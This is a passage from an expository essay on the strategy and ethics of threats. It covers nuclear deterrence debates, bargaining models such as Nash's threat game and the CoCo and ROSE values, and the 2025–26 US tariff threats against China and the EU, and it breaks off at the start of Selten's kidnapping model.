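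The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued against Gauthier from Gauthier's own premises. Before an attack, the best disposition to have is one that leads to retaliation, but after an attack it is one that doesn't. An agent that acts on the best disposition should therefore change its disposition after an attack and not retaliate. Gauthier could reply that the best kind of agent to be is one that keeps its old dispositions. MacIntosh thinks this reply has the same problem, because after the attack that is no longer the best kind of agent to be.

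Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tested Gauthier's view with a case about the target of a threat. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave, so she trains herself to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse and die. He later added the condition that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life go better. Parfit responded by supposing that the disposition had once saved her life and that a rescue party had just landed. Gauthier's revised rule still implies that she should refuse and die, which Parfit found absurd. It may be irrational for her to act on a disposition that is in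 her interests to have.

Parfit also objected to inferring that a theory of rationality is true because people who believe it do better, since a false belief can be useful. This inference seems to me the weakest point in Gauthier's original argument. It shows why a government would like retaliation to be rational, but that isn't evidence that retaliation is rational.

MacIntosh argued instead that it is rational for the defender to change its preferences before the attack. If it comes to prefer retaliation, the defender can intend to retaliate and do so without acting against its preferences. By Schelling's preference test, its threat then becomes a warning, like that of the gangster who trains himself to enjoy arson. Lewis had discussed a similar idea in a footnote, where he noted that a desire for revenge that someone has planted in himself may conflict with everything else he wants, so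 satisfying it would be rational only in a minimal sense.

### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of the most extreme threats. He now held that keeping a commitment is rational only if one expects to do better by keeping it than if one had never made it.

Promises often pass this test. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich man who can detect intentions will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By morning, whether she gets the money is already settled, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier says she should drink it anyway, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Many philosophers, including Kavka, disagree.

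It is normally irrational to carry out a failed threat, because doing so leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener with a ruined lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Since he knows it would be irrational to carry out the threat, he can't sincerely make it.

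A policy of making threats can still be rational. A firm that has gained $100 million from its reputation for retaliating against competitors that cut prices can fight a price war that costs it $30 million and still be $70 million better off than without the policy. But no earlier gains could compensate a country for its own destruction. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat", even when doing so would give it the best prospects. He admitted that rational agents might therefore do worse than agents who could bind themselves to anything. His conclusion conflicts with theories that judge whole policies rather than single acts.

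### What a commander would know

All these arguments assume that retaliation would be useless and that the defender would know it. Lewis thought this so unrealistic that he compared it to supposing that the Devil could buy and sell souls. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack would stop the war or provoke another strike. A counterattack might achieve nothing, or it might be the only way to save the country.

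Lewis therefore thought that a government needs only to intend whatever counterattack would be right in the circumstances. Even a counterattack on the enemy's remaining missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure that the counterattack would stop there. In the terms used here, much of what looks like a threat would then be a warning. Kavka and Kenny objected that the government would still need a final threat of all-out revenge, in addition to the lesser ones, to keep a nuclear war from escalating. Lewis replied that nobody under an all-out attack could recognise it as one, so the defender would still hope to save something by responding.

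This reply is persuasive when the attack is on the defender's own country, but less so when it is on an ally. If an enemy invades a distant ally and leaves the defender's cities alone, the defender knows exactly what it still has to lose, so the enemy has better reason to doubt that the defender will use its nuclear weapons.

### How likely punishment has to be

A threat can work even if the target isn't certain that the threatener would carry it out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, analyses threats as a game in which the target resists or complies and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes the target. The target's decision depends on its critical risk, the probability of punishment at which it is indifferent between resisting and complying.

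Suppose the target would lose 20 by complying, nothing by resisting if it goes unpunished, and 100 by resisting if it is punished. If it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of punishment, it resists, because its expected loss from resisting is only 15. At 25 per cent, that expected loss rises to 25, so it complies. Its critical risk is 20 per cent, the loss from complying divided by the loss from punished resistance.

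Nuclear weapons lower the critical risk by making punishment worse. If the target would lose 20 by complying and 2,000 instead of 100 if punished, the critical risk falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and a threat that the target almost entirely disbelieves may still work. But making the punishment 20 times worse helps only if the threat remains more than a twentieth as believable. A larger demand raises the critical risk. If the target would lose 60 by complying and 100 if punished, it resists unless it thinks punishment is more than 60 per cent likely.

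The target also has to believe that complying will keep it safe. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. In the first example, if the target thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of being attacked despite complying, its expected loss from complying rises from 20 to 40, which doubles its critical risk. A threat to answer any offence with an all-out attack is also dangerous, because an enemy who has decided to offend anyway might as well begin with an all-out attack.

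Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit it would lose by backing down, leave the target unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or seem irrational or actually be so, as he thought Hitler was. He considered successful blackmail an art because the target's estimates of losses and risks are subjective. Nuclear strategists have relied on several versions of these methods, and each creates its own risk of a war that nobody wants.

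### Automatic and delegated retaliation

A machine that retaliates automatically removes the choice the defender would regret. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, notes that it also changes the moral question, because the defender makes the threat and decides to carry it out in a single act, while there is still an attack to prevent. Some philosophers have argued that if it is permissible to set up such a machine, it must also be permissible to do by hand what the machine would have done. Finkelstein objects that this assumes away the hardest part of the problem, whether anyone could justify choosing to retaliate by hand. The argument also permits too much. Larry Alexander, one of its defenders, accepted that it would allow a town to protect the courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun, as long as it gave trespassers enough notice.

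The practical danger is a false alarm. If a machine had a one in a thousand chance each year of mistaking something else for an attack, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 years would be about 5 per cent. A person might recognise the mistake, but the machine is designed to remove the possibility that a person would hold back.

The best-known real system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, seems not to have been fully automatic. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and researchers who interviewed them, such as Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who described it publicly in 1993. By these accounts, the leadership would first have to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker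 would decide whether to launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. It is much less certain how the system works today and how much of it is automatic.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. But it could reassure Soviet leaders that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation, which gave them less reason to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the danger of accidental war in one respect while increasing it in another.

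A government can give the decision to people who are more willing to retaliate, instead of to a machine. Schelling mentioned 1950s proposals for "nuclear sharing", which would have put weapons in the hands of the allies with the strongest resolve. An ally facing invasion might be more willing to use them than a government an ocean away. But it might also use them too soon or take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the country that supplied the weapons would share the consequences.

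### Troops as a tripwire

A small force stationed in an ally's territory can commit a government to defending that ally even if the force could not stop an invasion. The Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War were far too weak to defend the city. But an attacker would have had to kill or capture American, British and French soldiers, and their governments would then have found it hard to stay out of the war. In Ellsberg's terms, the soldiers are a forfeit. Their deaths would make doing nothing worse for their governments, although a nuclear war would be just as disastrous as before.

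A tripwire also shifts the last clear choice to the other side. Once the defender's troops are in place, the attacker has to decide whether to start a war with the defender, whereas before, the defender had to decide whether to enter one. This resembles Schelling's example of a driver who can no longer stop, except that the defender can still withdraw after the attack, and the attacker may guess that it will.

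With a tripwire force in place, a border clash or a local commander's mistake could draw in a government that would rather have ignored it. And if the attacker doubts the threat, the soldiers die without having deterred the attack. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that small forces often fail to deter because an attacker can seize what it wants before reinforcements arrive. Larger forces avoid this problem by making the attack itself less likely to succeed. However, Schelling noted that preparing to fight a limited war can weaken a threat of massive retaliation, since it shows that the defender has a less drastic alternative.

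### Threats that leave something to chance

A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a limited dispute. It can more plausibly threaten to do something that might lead to one, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. It can create this risk by moving its forces close to the enemy's, putting them on higher alert or letting a crisis continue. The government chooses to take the risk, but it does not fully control whether accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised acts then lead to war.

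The risk of war has to be large enough to make the target comply. In the earlier example, the target complies only if resisting carries more than a 20 per cent risk of a war in which it would lose 100. The risk also has to be small enough for the threatener to accept, because the threat may fail. Suppose the threatener gains 30 if the target complies, gains nothing if the target resists without a war, and loses 200 in a war. Suppose also that the target will resist whatever the risk with probability *p*, like the stubborn players in the laboratory, and that resistance leads to war with probability *r*. The threatener then expects to gain 30(1 − *p*) from compliance and lose 200*pr* from war, so the threat is worth making only if *r* is below 30(1 − *p*)/(200*p*).

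| Chance that the target is stubborn | Highest risk of war the threatener can accept | Risks that work for both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | above 20% |
| 25% | 45% | 20% to 45% |
| 40% | 22.5% | 20% to 22.5% |
| 50% | 15% | none |

In the second row, the threatener would lose 27.5 on average by threatening certain war but gain 12 by threatening a 21 per cent risk of war. The weaker threat is better because it still persuades an ordinary target and does much less harm if the target is stubborn. It is also easier to believe, since the threatener would lose 42 on average by carrying it out, instead of 200. In the last row, no threat is worth making, because any risk high enough to persuade an ordinary target is too dangerous when the target is as likely as not to be stubborn.

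In practice, neither side knows these numbers, and the risk builds up over time. If each day of a crisis carries a 5 per cent chance of war, the cumulative chance passes 20 per cent on the fifth day. But the danger a target has already survived doesn't affect its choice after four days, which is between giving in now and waiting another day. Waiting adds a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 instead of 20, but the other side may give in first, which would save the target 20. With these figures, waiting another day is worthwhile if the other side has more than about a 21 per cent chance of giving in that day, provided that war has not broken out. This is a war of attrition like the one between stubborn bargainers, except that waiting risks a catastrophe rather than a smaller share.

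The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example. The United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles, and the Soviet Union withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a dynamic game of chicken in which both sides practise brinkmanship. The two-sided treatment matters because each government was threatening the other with a danger that it also faced. Neither government fully controlled that danger, and at the height of the crisis Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's approval. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

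If Kennedy's estimate was anywhere near right, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, because a gamble with a one in three chance of disaster would still end peacefully two times in three.

### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence aims to stop the target from doing something, while compellence aims to make it act or undo something it has already done. *Credible Commitments*, a text on national security strategy, uses the example of North Korea's nuclear programme. Other countries could try to deter the programme or compel North Korea to abandon it, and for either purpose they could threaten a punishment, such as limited strikes, or promise a reward, such as new power plants. The text argues that in practice threats work best for deterrence and promises for compellence.

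Deterrent and compellent threats differ in timing, initiative and monitoring. To deter, the defender can set up a tripwire and wait, acting only if the target crosses it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. If the deadline passes without compliance, the threatener has to make the next move and take responsibility for the harm. It also has to check whether the target has done enough, which is harder than noticing an invasion. The target has to give in visibly, which may lose it support at home and encourage further demands.

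Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). Their dataset covers more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in the target's behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states, and they found no nuclear advantage after adding statistical controls. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to compellence because they are useless for seizing disputed territory and using them would badly damage the threatener's own interests.

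Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). In 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states, the state with the larger arsenal got its way a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for the state with the smaller arsenal. Kroenig argues that this is because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one. In the example above, reducing the threatener's loss from 200 to 100 would double the highest risk it could accept.

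The two findings concern different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with states that had no nuclear weapons, and most of the threats in their data did not mention nuclear weapons. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones and counted deterrence as well as compellence. His 52 observations come from only about 20 crises, with each pair of states counted twice, once from each side, so a few crises can strongly affect the result. States with larger arsenals also tend to have other advantages, such as stronger conventional forces.

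Both studies are also limited because governments choose when to make threats. A weak state that expects a nuclear power to get its way may give in before anyone threatens it, so no threat enters the data. The recorded threats are disproportionately ones that targets were inclined to resist, which could hide a real nuclear advantage. Successful deterrence is even harder to count, because the absence of an attack looks the same whether a threat prevented one or nobody had planned one.

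Russia's threats since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show the same difficulty. On the first day, President Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO countries did not send troops to fight, but they did send weapons, at first mainly for short-range defence and later tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, which several governments allowed Ukraine to fire into Russia in 2024. The threats may have deterred direct intervention, but in December 2021 President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so it is unclear how much the later threats changed. Their clearest effect may have been to slow the military aid. Western governments added one kind of weapon at a time, which kept each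 step small enough that Russia would have found nuclear retaliation hard to justify, but also gave Russian forces time to prepare.

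## Tariff threats between the United States, China and the European Union

A tariff is a tax on imports. A government can impose one and lift it a week later, whereas carrying out a nuclear threat could destroy both sides. Tariffs hurt foreign exporters, who sell less, but they also hurt the country that imposes them, because its importers pay the tax and pass much of it on to their customers. In 2025 and 2026 President Donald Trump repeatedly threatened China and the European Union with tariffs. The table lists the main threats that came with a deadline or a condition.

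| Date | Threat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 200% on EU wine and spirits unless the EU drops a planned tariff on American whiskey | The EU left bourbon off its list in April, and Trump never imposed the tariff |
| 7 April 2025 | Another 50% on China unless it withdraws its retaliation by 8 April | China refused, and Trump imposed it on 9 April |
| 23 May 2025 | 50% on the EU from 1 June | Trump postponed it two days later |
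| 12 July 2025 | 30% on the EU from 1 August | The EU accepted 15% on most goods on 27 July |
| 10 October 2025 | Another 100% on China from 1 November | Trump dropped it when China suspended new export controls |
| 17 January 2026 | 10% on eight European countries from 1 February, rising to 25% in June, until the US can buy Greenland | Trump withdrew it on 21 January |
| 25 November 2026 | 15% on the EU, possibly 20%, and 20% on China, possibly 40% | Undecided in early December |

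### China's counter-threats

In February and March 2025, Trump imposed tariffs of 20 per cent on Chinese goods, blaming China for the trade in the opioid fentanyl. On 2 April he added 34 per cent as part of his "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, and China responded with 34 per cent on American goods. By 11 April, after China had ignored Trump's deadline, the new American tariffs came to 145 per cent and China's to 125 per cent. Raising a tariff is no longer a threat once it has stopped trade, and China then announced that it would ignore any further increases because American goods could no longer sell there at those rates.

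China had a more effective threat in rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, missiles and many other products. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April it began requiring licences for exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were about 75% lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

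On 12 May, in Geneva, both countries cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The United States soon complained that China was still issuing licences too slowly, and restricted exports of chip-design software and jet engine parts. The two governments settled that dispute in London in June, but it resumed on a larger scale in October. The United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened the extra 100 per cent the next day.

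Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. Trump dropped the new tariff, halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent and suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. It kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, so it could still slow shipments without openly breaking the truce.

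### The European Union holds back

In April 2025 the EU's members approved tariffs on about €21 billion of American goods in response to Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium. The members suspended their tariffs the next day, after Trump cut his new 20 per cent tariff on most European goods to 10 per cent for 90 days. In July they approved a package of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, to start on 7 August if there was no deal. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reached a deal with Trump in Turnberry, Scotland. The EU accepted a 15 per cent ceiling on American tariffs on most of its goods, promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods, and suspended the package. American tariffs on steel and aluminium stayed at 50 per cent.

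The EU also has a law designed for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a policy that the EU or one of its members is entitled to choose. The EU can respond with tariffs or with restrictions on trade in services, public contracts, investment and intellectual property rights. At least 15 of the 27 members, with 65 per cent of the population, must agree that there has been coercion, so no single country can block a response. But the procedure can take up to a year, and the law does not commit the EU to retaliate, because the members decide at each stage whether to continue.

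The dispute over Greenland was the clearest case for using the law, because Trump was demanding territory from Denmark rather than better terms of trade. French President Emmanuel Macron called on the EU to use it. The suspension of the €93 billion package was also due to end in early February, so the EU would have retaliated unless its members renewed the suspension. Trump withdrew his threat after meeting NATO's secretary general, and the EU renewed the suspension.

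According to HeadTopics' *تهدید ترامپ به تعرفه‌های جدید بر کالاهای اتحادیه اروپا*, a Persian news summary, the EU had still not retaliated by the end of the year and the package remained suspended, although the European steel industry's association reported that steel exports to the United States had fallen by 34 per cent.

### The Supreme Court limits the president

Trump based his reciprocal and fentanyl tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He read the act as letting him tax any country's goods at any rate, starting almost at once. A trade court ruled against him in May 2025, and an appeals court did the same in August. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect his tariffs on steel and cars, which rest on a national security law.

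Trump replaced some of the lost tariffs under another law, which allows at most 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. For a lasting replacement, he turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. His administration opened investigations in March and proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners on 25 November (Ventura, 2026, *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More*). It accuses them of subsidising industries that produce more than the world can absorb. Veja's *A resposta da União Europeia às novas tarifas de Trump* lists public consultation and a hearing on 14 January 2027 among the remaining steps, though the hearing may concern only Brazil.

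The new procedure is slower, so targets have time to negotiate or find other customers. It also makes it harder for a president to impose a new tariff over each dispute. Trump still threatened the EU with tariffs in the summer of 2026 over its fines on American technology companies, according to Antena 3's *Trump anunță noi tarife vamale împotriva Europei*, and later over a proposal to make Canada an associate member, according to Європейська правда's *У Єврокомісії відкинули звинувачення Трампа* (2026).

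The November proposals also contain threats. The basic rate for the EU is 15 per cent, the ceiling agreed at Turnberry, but Antena 3 reports that it could rise to 20. Veja reports a rate of 20 per cent for China, rising to 40 if China breaks the truce. The threat of higher rates gives the EU and China a reason to keep their earlier promises, including those they made under threat of tariffs that the Supreme Court later ruled unlawful.

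### How a threat changes the split

Trump's tariffs and China's export controls both made a failure to agree worse for the other side. John Nash analysed such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which also introduced his demand game. He added an earlier stage in which each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Each side sees the other's choice before they bargain. If they don't agree, both must carry out their threats, and the result is the disagreement point.

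Suppose countries A and B would gain 10 in total from a trade agreement and nothing without one, and that they can transfer gains between them, for example through payments. Each then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of their joint gain from agreeing, so without threats each gets 5.

Now suppose A can commit to imposing a tariff if talks fail, and the tariff would cost B 6 and A 1. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −6). An agreement then creates 10 and avoids a joint loss of 7, so it is worth 17, and each side gets 8.5 more than its disagreement payoff. A ends up with 7.5 and B with 2.5, although A never imposes the tariff. If the tariff would instead cost each side 2, the disagreement point would be (−2, −2) and the split would still be 5 and 5. In general, a threat raises the threatener's payoff by half the difference between the target's cost and the threatener's own.

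This seems to contradict Schelling, who denied that a threat has to hurt the target more than the threatener. But Schelling's target can only comply or suffer the punishment, whereas in Nash's model the target, B, can still bargain and use A's wish to avoid the tariff as leverage.

B can make threats too. In the next table, A would lose 4 from weak retaliation and 7 from strong retaliation, and B would lose 2 from either. Each cell gives A's share first.

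| | B makes no threat | B threatens weak retaliation | B threatens strong retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| **A threatens the tariff** | 7.5, 2.5 | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

Each side does better by making its strongest threat, whatever the other does. When both do so, in the bottom right cell, the threats cancel out and the split is equal again, but if the talks failed, each side would lose 8 instead of just missing a deal. Nash's model assumes that talks never fail. If the two sides made incompatible final offers, as at General Electric, they would carry out their threats and both end up far worse off than if they had made none.

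China's position resembles the right-hand column. China earns little from exporting rare earths, but a shortage can stop factories that make far more valuable products. The threat to restrict exports may weaken with use, since every interruption encourages other countries to open their own mines and refineries.

The EU seems closer to the middle column. Its tariffs would have hurt European importers as well as American exporters, and its members disagreed about which goods to risk. It also depended on the United States for military protection and for help to Ukraine, so a wider quarrel could have damaged much more than its trade. Even so, in the model B raises its share from 2.5 to 3.5 by threatening weak retaliation rather than none. The EU did threaten retaliation in July 2025, but unlike B, it was not bound to its threat. It could suspend its package at any time, so the United States had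 reason to doubt that it would follow through.

### The CoCo value

An arbitrator could apply Nash's reasoning directly and divide the gains according to what each side could do to the other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, offer a formula for doing so, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It applies to two players who can pay each other, and it splits their game into two parts. If *A* and *B* stand for the two players' payoffs from each combination of actions, then

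(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

In the first part, the players have identical interests, so they choose the actions with the highest total and share it equally. In the second, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to finish as far ahead as possible. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that such a contest has a single value. The CoCo value adds the results of the two parts. The players don't actually play out the contest, but the stronger one receives a payment equal to what it would have won.

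Kalai and Kalai illustrate the formula with a player who can give up $1 to provide the other with $3. The highest total is $2, or $1 each. In the contest, the first player would decline and neither would come out ahead, so the equal split needs no adjustment. The first player should therefore give up the $1 and receive $2 from the other, which leaves both with $1.

In the tariff example, suppose trade without the tariff gives each country 5, so the highest total is 10 and half of it is 5. In the contest, A would impose the tariff because it would end up 5 ahead of B. Adding half of that lead to A's 5 and subtracting it from B's gives a CoCo value of 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B, as in Nash's model. Kalai and Kalai point out that the main theories of bargaining with such threats, which several economists developed separately, all give the same result when two fully informed players can pay each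 other.

One argument for the CoCo value is that giving a player an extra option never lowers that player's share. Another is that parties might abandon a rule that ignored power. If A could get 7.5 by threatening B, it would have little reason to accept an arbitrator who awarded it 5. Kalai and Kalai recommend the value to arbitrators or to the parties themselves, and do not claim that it describes how people bargain.

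The main objection is that the value rewards finding new ways to do harm. If A's tariff would cost B 12 instead of 6, A gets 10.5 and B gets −0.5, so B pays more than the whole surplus to avoid the tariff. Both sides would then have a reason to look for even more harmful threats, and might spend heavily on threats that cancel out.

The formula also does not extend easily to larger groups, or to cases where the parties can't pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, provide a new foundation for a related value that applies to any number of players. They note that economists have rarely used this value, partly because it was hard to compute from the older definition.

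### The ROSE value

A newer proposal, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, is meant to remove the reward for building weapons. With two players, it gives each the average of what they would get by moving first and by moving second. The first player commits to an action, assuming that the second will respond in its own interest rather than to punish. The first player then pays the second just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff, and keeps the rest of the gain. If a different first action would have made the total higher, the second player pays the first just enough to switch and keeps the rest of that gain.

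With the simple tariff, A gains nothing by going first and imposing it. Trade gives A 5, while the tariff would leave A with −1 and B with −6, and A could extract nothing from B. Each country gets 5 whoever goes first, so the ROSE value is 5 for each. Making the tariff more harmful to B would not change this.

A conditional threat is more difficult. Suppose B has a regulation that A dislikes. Without a tariff, each country gets 5 if B keeps the regulation, while A gets 7 and B gets 2 if B drops it. A can announce a tariff that applies only if B keeps the regulation. With the tariff in place, A gets −1 and B gets −6.

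If A goes first, it announces the tariff. B's best response is to drop the regulation and take 2, which leaves A with 7. But the total is then 9 rather than 10, so B keeps the regulation and pays A to withdraw the tariff. A still gets 7 and B gets 3. If B goes first, it keeps the regulation and each gets 5. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 6 and B gets 4, so the threat earns A 1, compared with 2.5 under the CoCo value.

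In this example, A would still gain only 1 from the threat if the tariff cost B 60, because A's gain depends on how much it wants B to drop the regulation. But even that gain makes the threat worthwhile. A rule that gave the threat no influence would have to distinguish threats from promises, which can be hard because a tariff that A waives if B complies can look very much like a reward for complying.

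The ROSE value also lacks the best feature of the CoCo value, which is that having an extra option never hurts a party. If B were unable to drop the regulation, perhaps because its constitution required it, the ROSE split would return to 5 and 5. B therefore loses 1 by being able to drop it, which gives parties a reason to limit their own options, as Schelling's negotiators do.

The ROSE value is provably the only rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions when just one player can act and the other can only pay. Its supporters have no equally convincing argument for the general case. The value also doesn't protect a player whose opponent rejects it. If A has already bound itself to the tariff, B can insist on 5 and lose 6, or give in. To avoid that position, B would need to make its insistence credible before A commits, and no rule for dividing gains shows how to do that.

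### Audience costs

Nash assumed that each side could bind itself to its threats. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders can do this by making threats in public, because voters may punish a leader who backs down. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost, and it works like the house buyer's forfeit. He expected audience costs to be higher in democracies, where voters can remove a leader more easily. A democratic leader who intended to carry out a threat could then prove it by making the threat in public, which a bluffer would be afraid to do.

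Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, doubt that public threats would reveal much when the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Voters would punish a leader who promised them a large share and then accepted less, so opponents have to offer more. Irresolute leaders would like those better offers too, so they copy any moderate promise. A resolute government could prove its resolve only by demanding more than the opponent would concede, and the conflict would happen anyway.

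Public threats can still prevent conflict in their model, but they do so by coercion. Suppose a government is dividing something worth 1 with an opponent, and conflict would leave the government with 0.4. The opponent will accept no less than 0.5 if it is resolute and no less than 0.3 if it isn't, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is resolute. If the government offers 0.3, it gets 0.7 if the opponent accepts and 0.4 if the opponent refuses, for an average of 0.52. Offering 0.5 would avoid conflict but leave the government with only 0.5, so the government offers 0.3 and takes a 60 per cent risk of conflict.

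Now suppose that both kinds of opponent have publicly committed to getting at least 0.4. The lowest offer worth making is then 0.4, which gives the government an average of 0.48. The government does better to offer 0.5 and avoid conflict, although it has learned nothing about its opponent.

Critics question whether voters impose such costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually make threats vague enough to back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier threat. In survey experiments, people disapprove more of an imaginary president who makes an empty threat than of one who stays out of a dispute. But a real president can explain the retreat, claim to have won a concession or rely on loyal supporters.

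Trump made his threats about as publicly as possible, often with a rate and a date, and his supporters did not obviously punish him for withdrawing many of them. Some of his other audiences punished him for carrying threats out. American share prices fell by about 12 per cent in the four trading days after he announced the reciprocal tariffs, and rose sharply when he suspended most of them. Veja links the Republicans' loss of their majority in Congress in November 2026 to anger at higher prices, which it blames partly on his trade policy. An audience that rewards retreat makes a threat less credible, because the target can see that carrying it out would be unpopular.

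### What withdrawn threats show

By May 2025, investors were calling the pattern "TACO", short for "Trump always chickens out", a term coined by the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong. Of the six threats in the first table that had run their course by December 2026, Trump carried out only the one against China in April 2025. He also carried out threats that are not in that table, including doubling the tariff on steel and imposing tariffs of 50 per cent on many goods from Brazil and India.

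Trump's withdrawal of earlier tariff threats doesn't seem to have made his threats worthless. American share prices fell by 2.7 per cent on the day he threatened China with an additional 100 per cent tariff, so investors thought he might mean it. A target may also heed a threat that is unlikely to be carried out if the harm would be large enough, as with nuclear threats. Discounting the threats can make them more dangerous. If falling markets persuade a president to retreat, investors who expect a retreat will stay calm and remove some of the pressure for one.

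A threat that is withdrawn may still have worked. Trump never imposed the 30 per cent tariff he threatened in July 2025, because the EU accepted a tariff of 15 per cent. He also withdrew his tariff threat over Greenland, although Denmark had not agreed to sell the island. Falling markets, Europe's preparations to retaliate, opposition in Congress and his talks with NATO could each explain that withdrawal. He may also have asked for more than he expected to get.

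Trump's motives matter because some of these tariffs may not have been threats. Veja reports that he considers tariffs essential for American manufacturing and government revenue, and for getting better trade deals. If he wanted a 15 per cent tariff for its own sake, announcing it was closer to a warning, and the higher rates were his threats. This would also explain why the agreements left tariffs in place. In Nash's model, parties that reach an agreement avoid all the waste of carrying out their threats, but at Turnberry the United States and the European Union agreed to keep part of the tariffs Trump had threatened.

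It is unclear whether China did better by fighting back than the EU did by holding back. China got Trump to reverse most of his April increase and drop the October one, but Chinese goods still faced higher American tariffs than European goods after both deals, and the November 2026 proposals would keep them higher. Without China's counter-threats, Trump might have treated it more harshly, or he might never have gone as high as 145 per cent. China's results also don't show what the EU would have gained by using its €93 billion package, since the EU had no equivalent of rare earths and had more to lose from a break with the United States.

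## Refusing to pay ransom

Like the European Union with its planned tariffs, a government that vows never to pay a ransom can back down. Before any kidnapping, it wants kidnappers to believe the vow, because then they have no reason to take its citizens for money. Once they hold a hostage, the vow has failed to deter that kidnapping, and paying may save a life for a sum the government can easily afford. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when its maker has good reason to adopt it but can foresee having good reason to abandon it later.

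### Selten's kidnapping game

Selten modeled the problem in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), two years before he published the chain-store paradox. A kidnapper takes a hostage and demands a ransom *D*. The family offers an amount *C*, which may be less than *D*, and the kidnapper either takes it and releases the hostage or kills the hostage. In either case, the police catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

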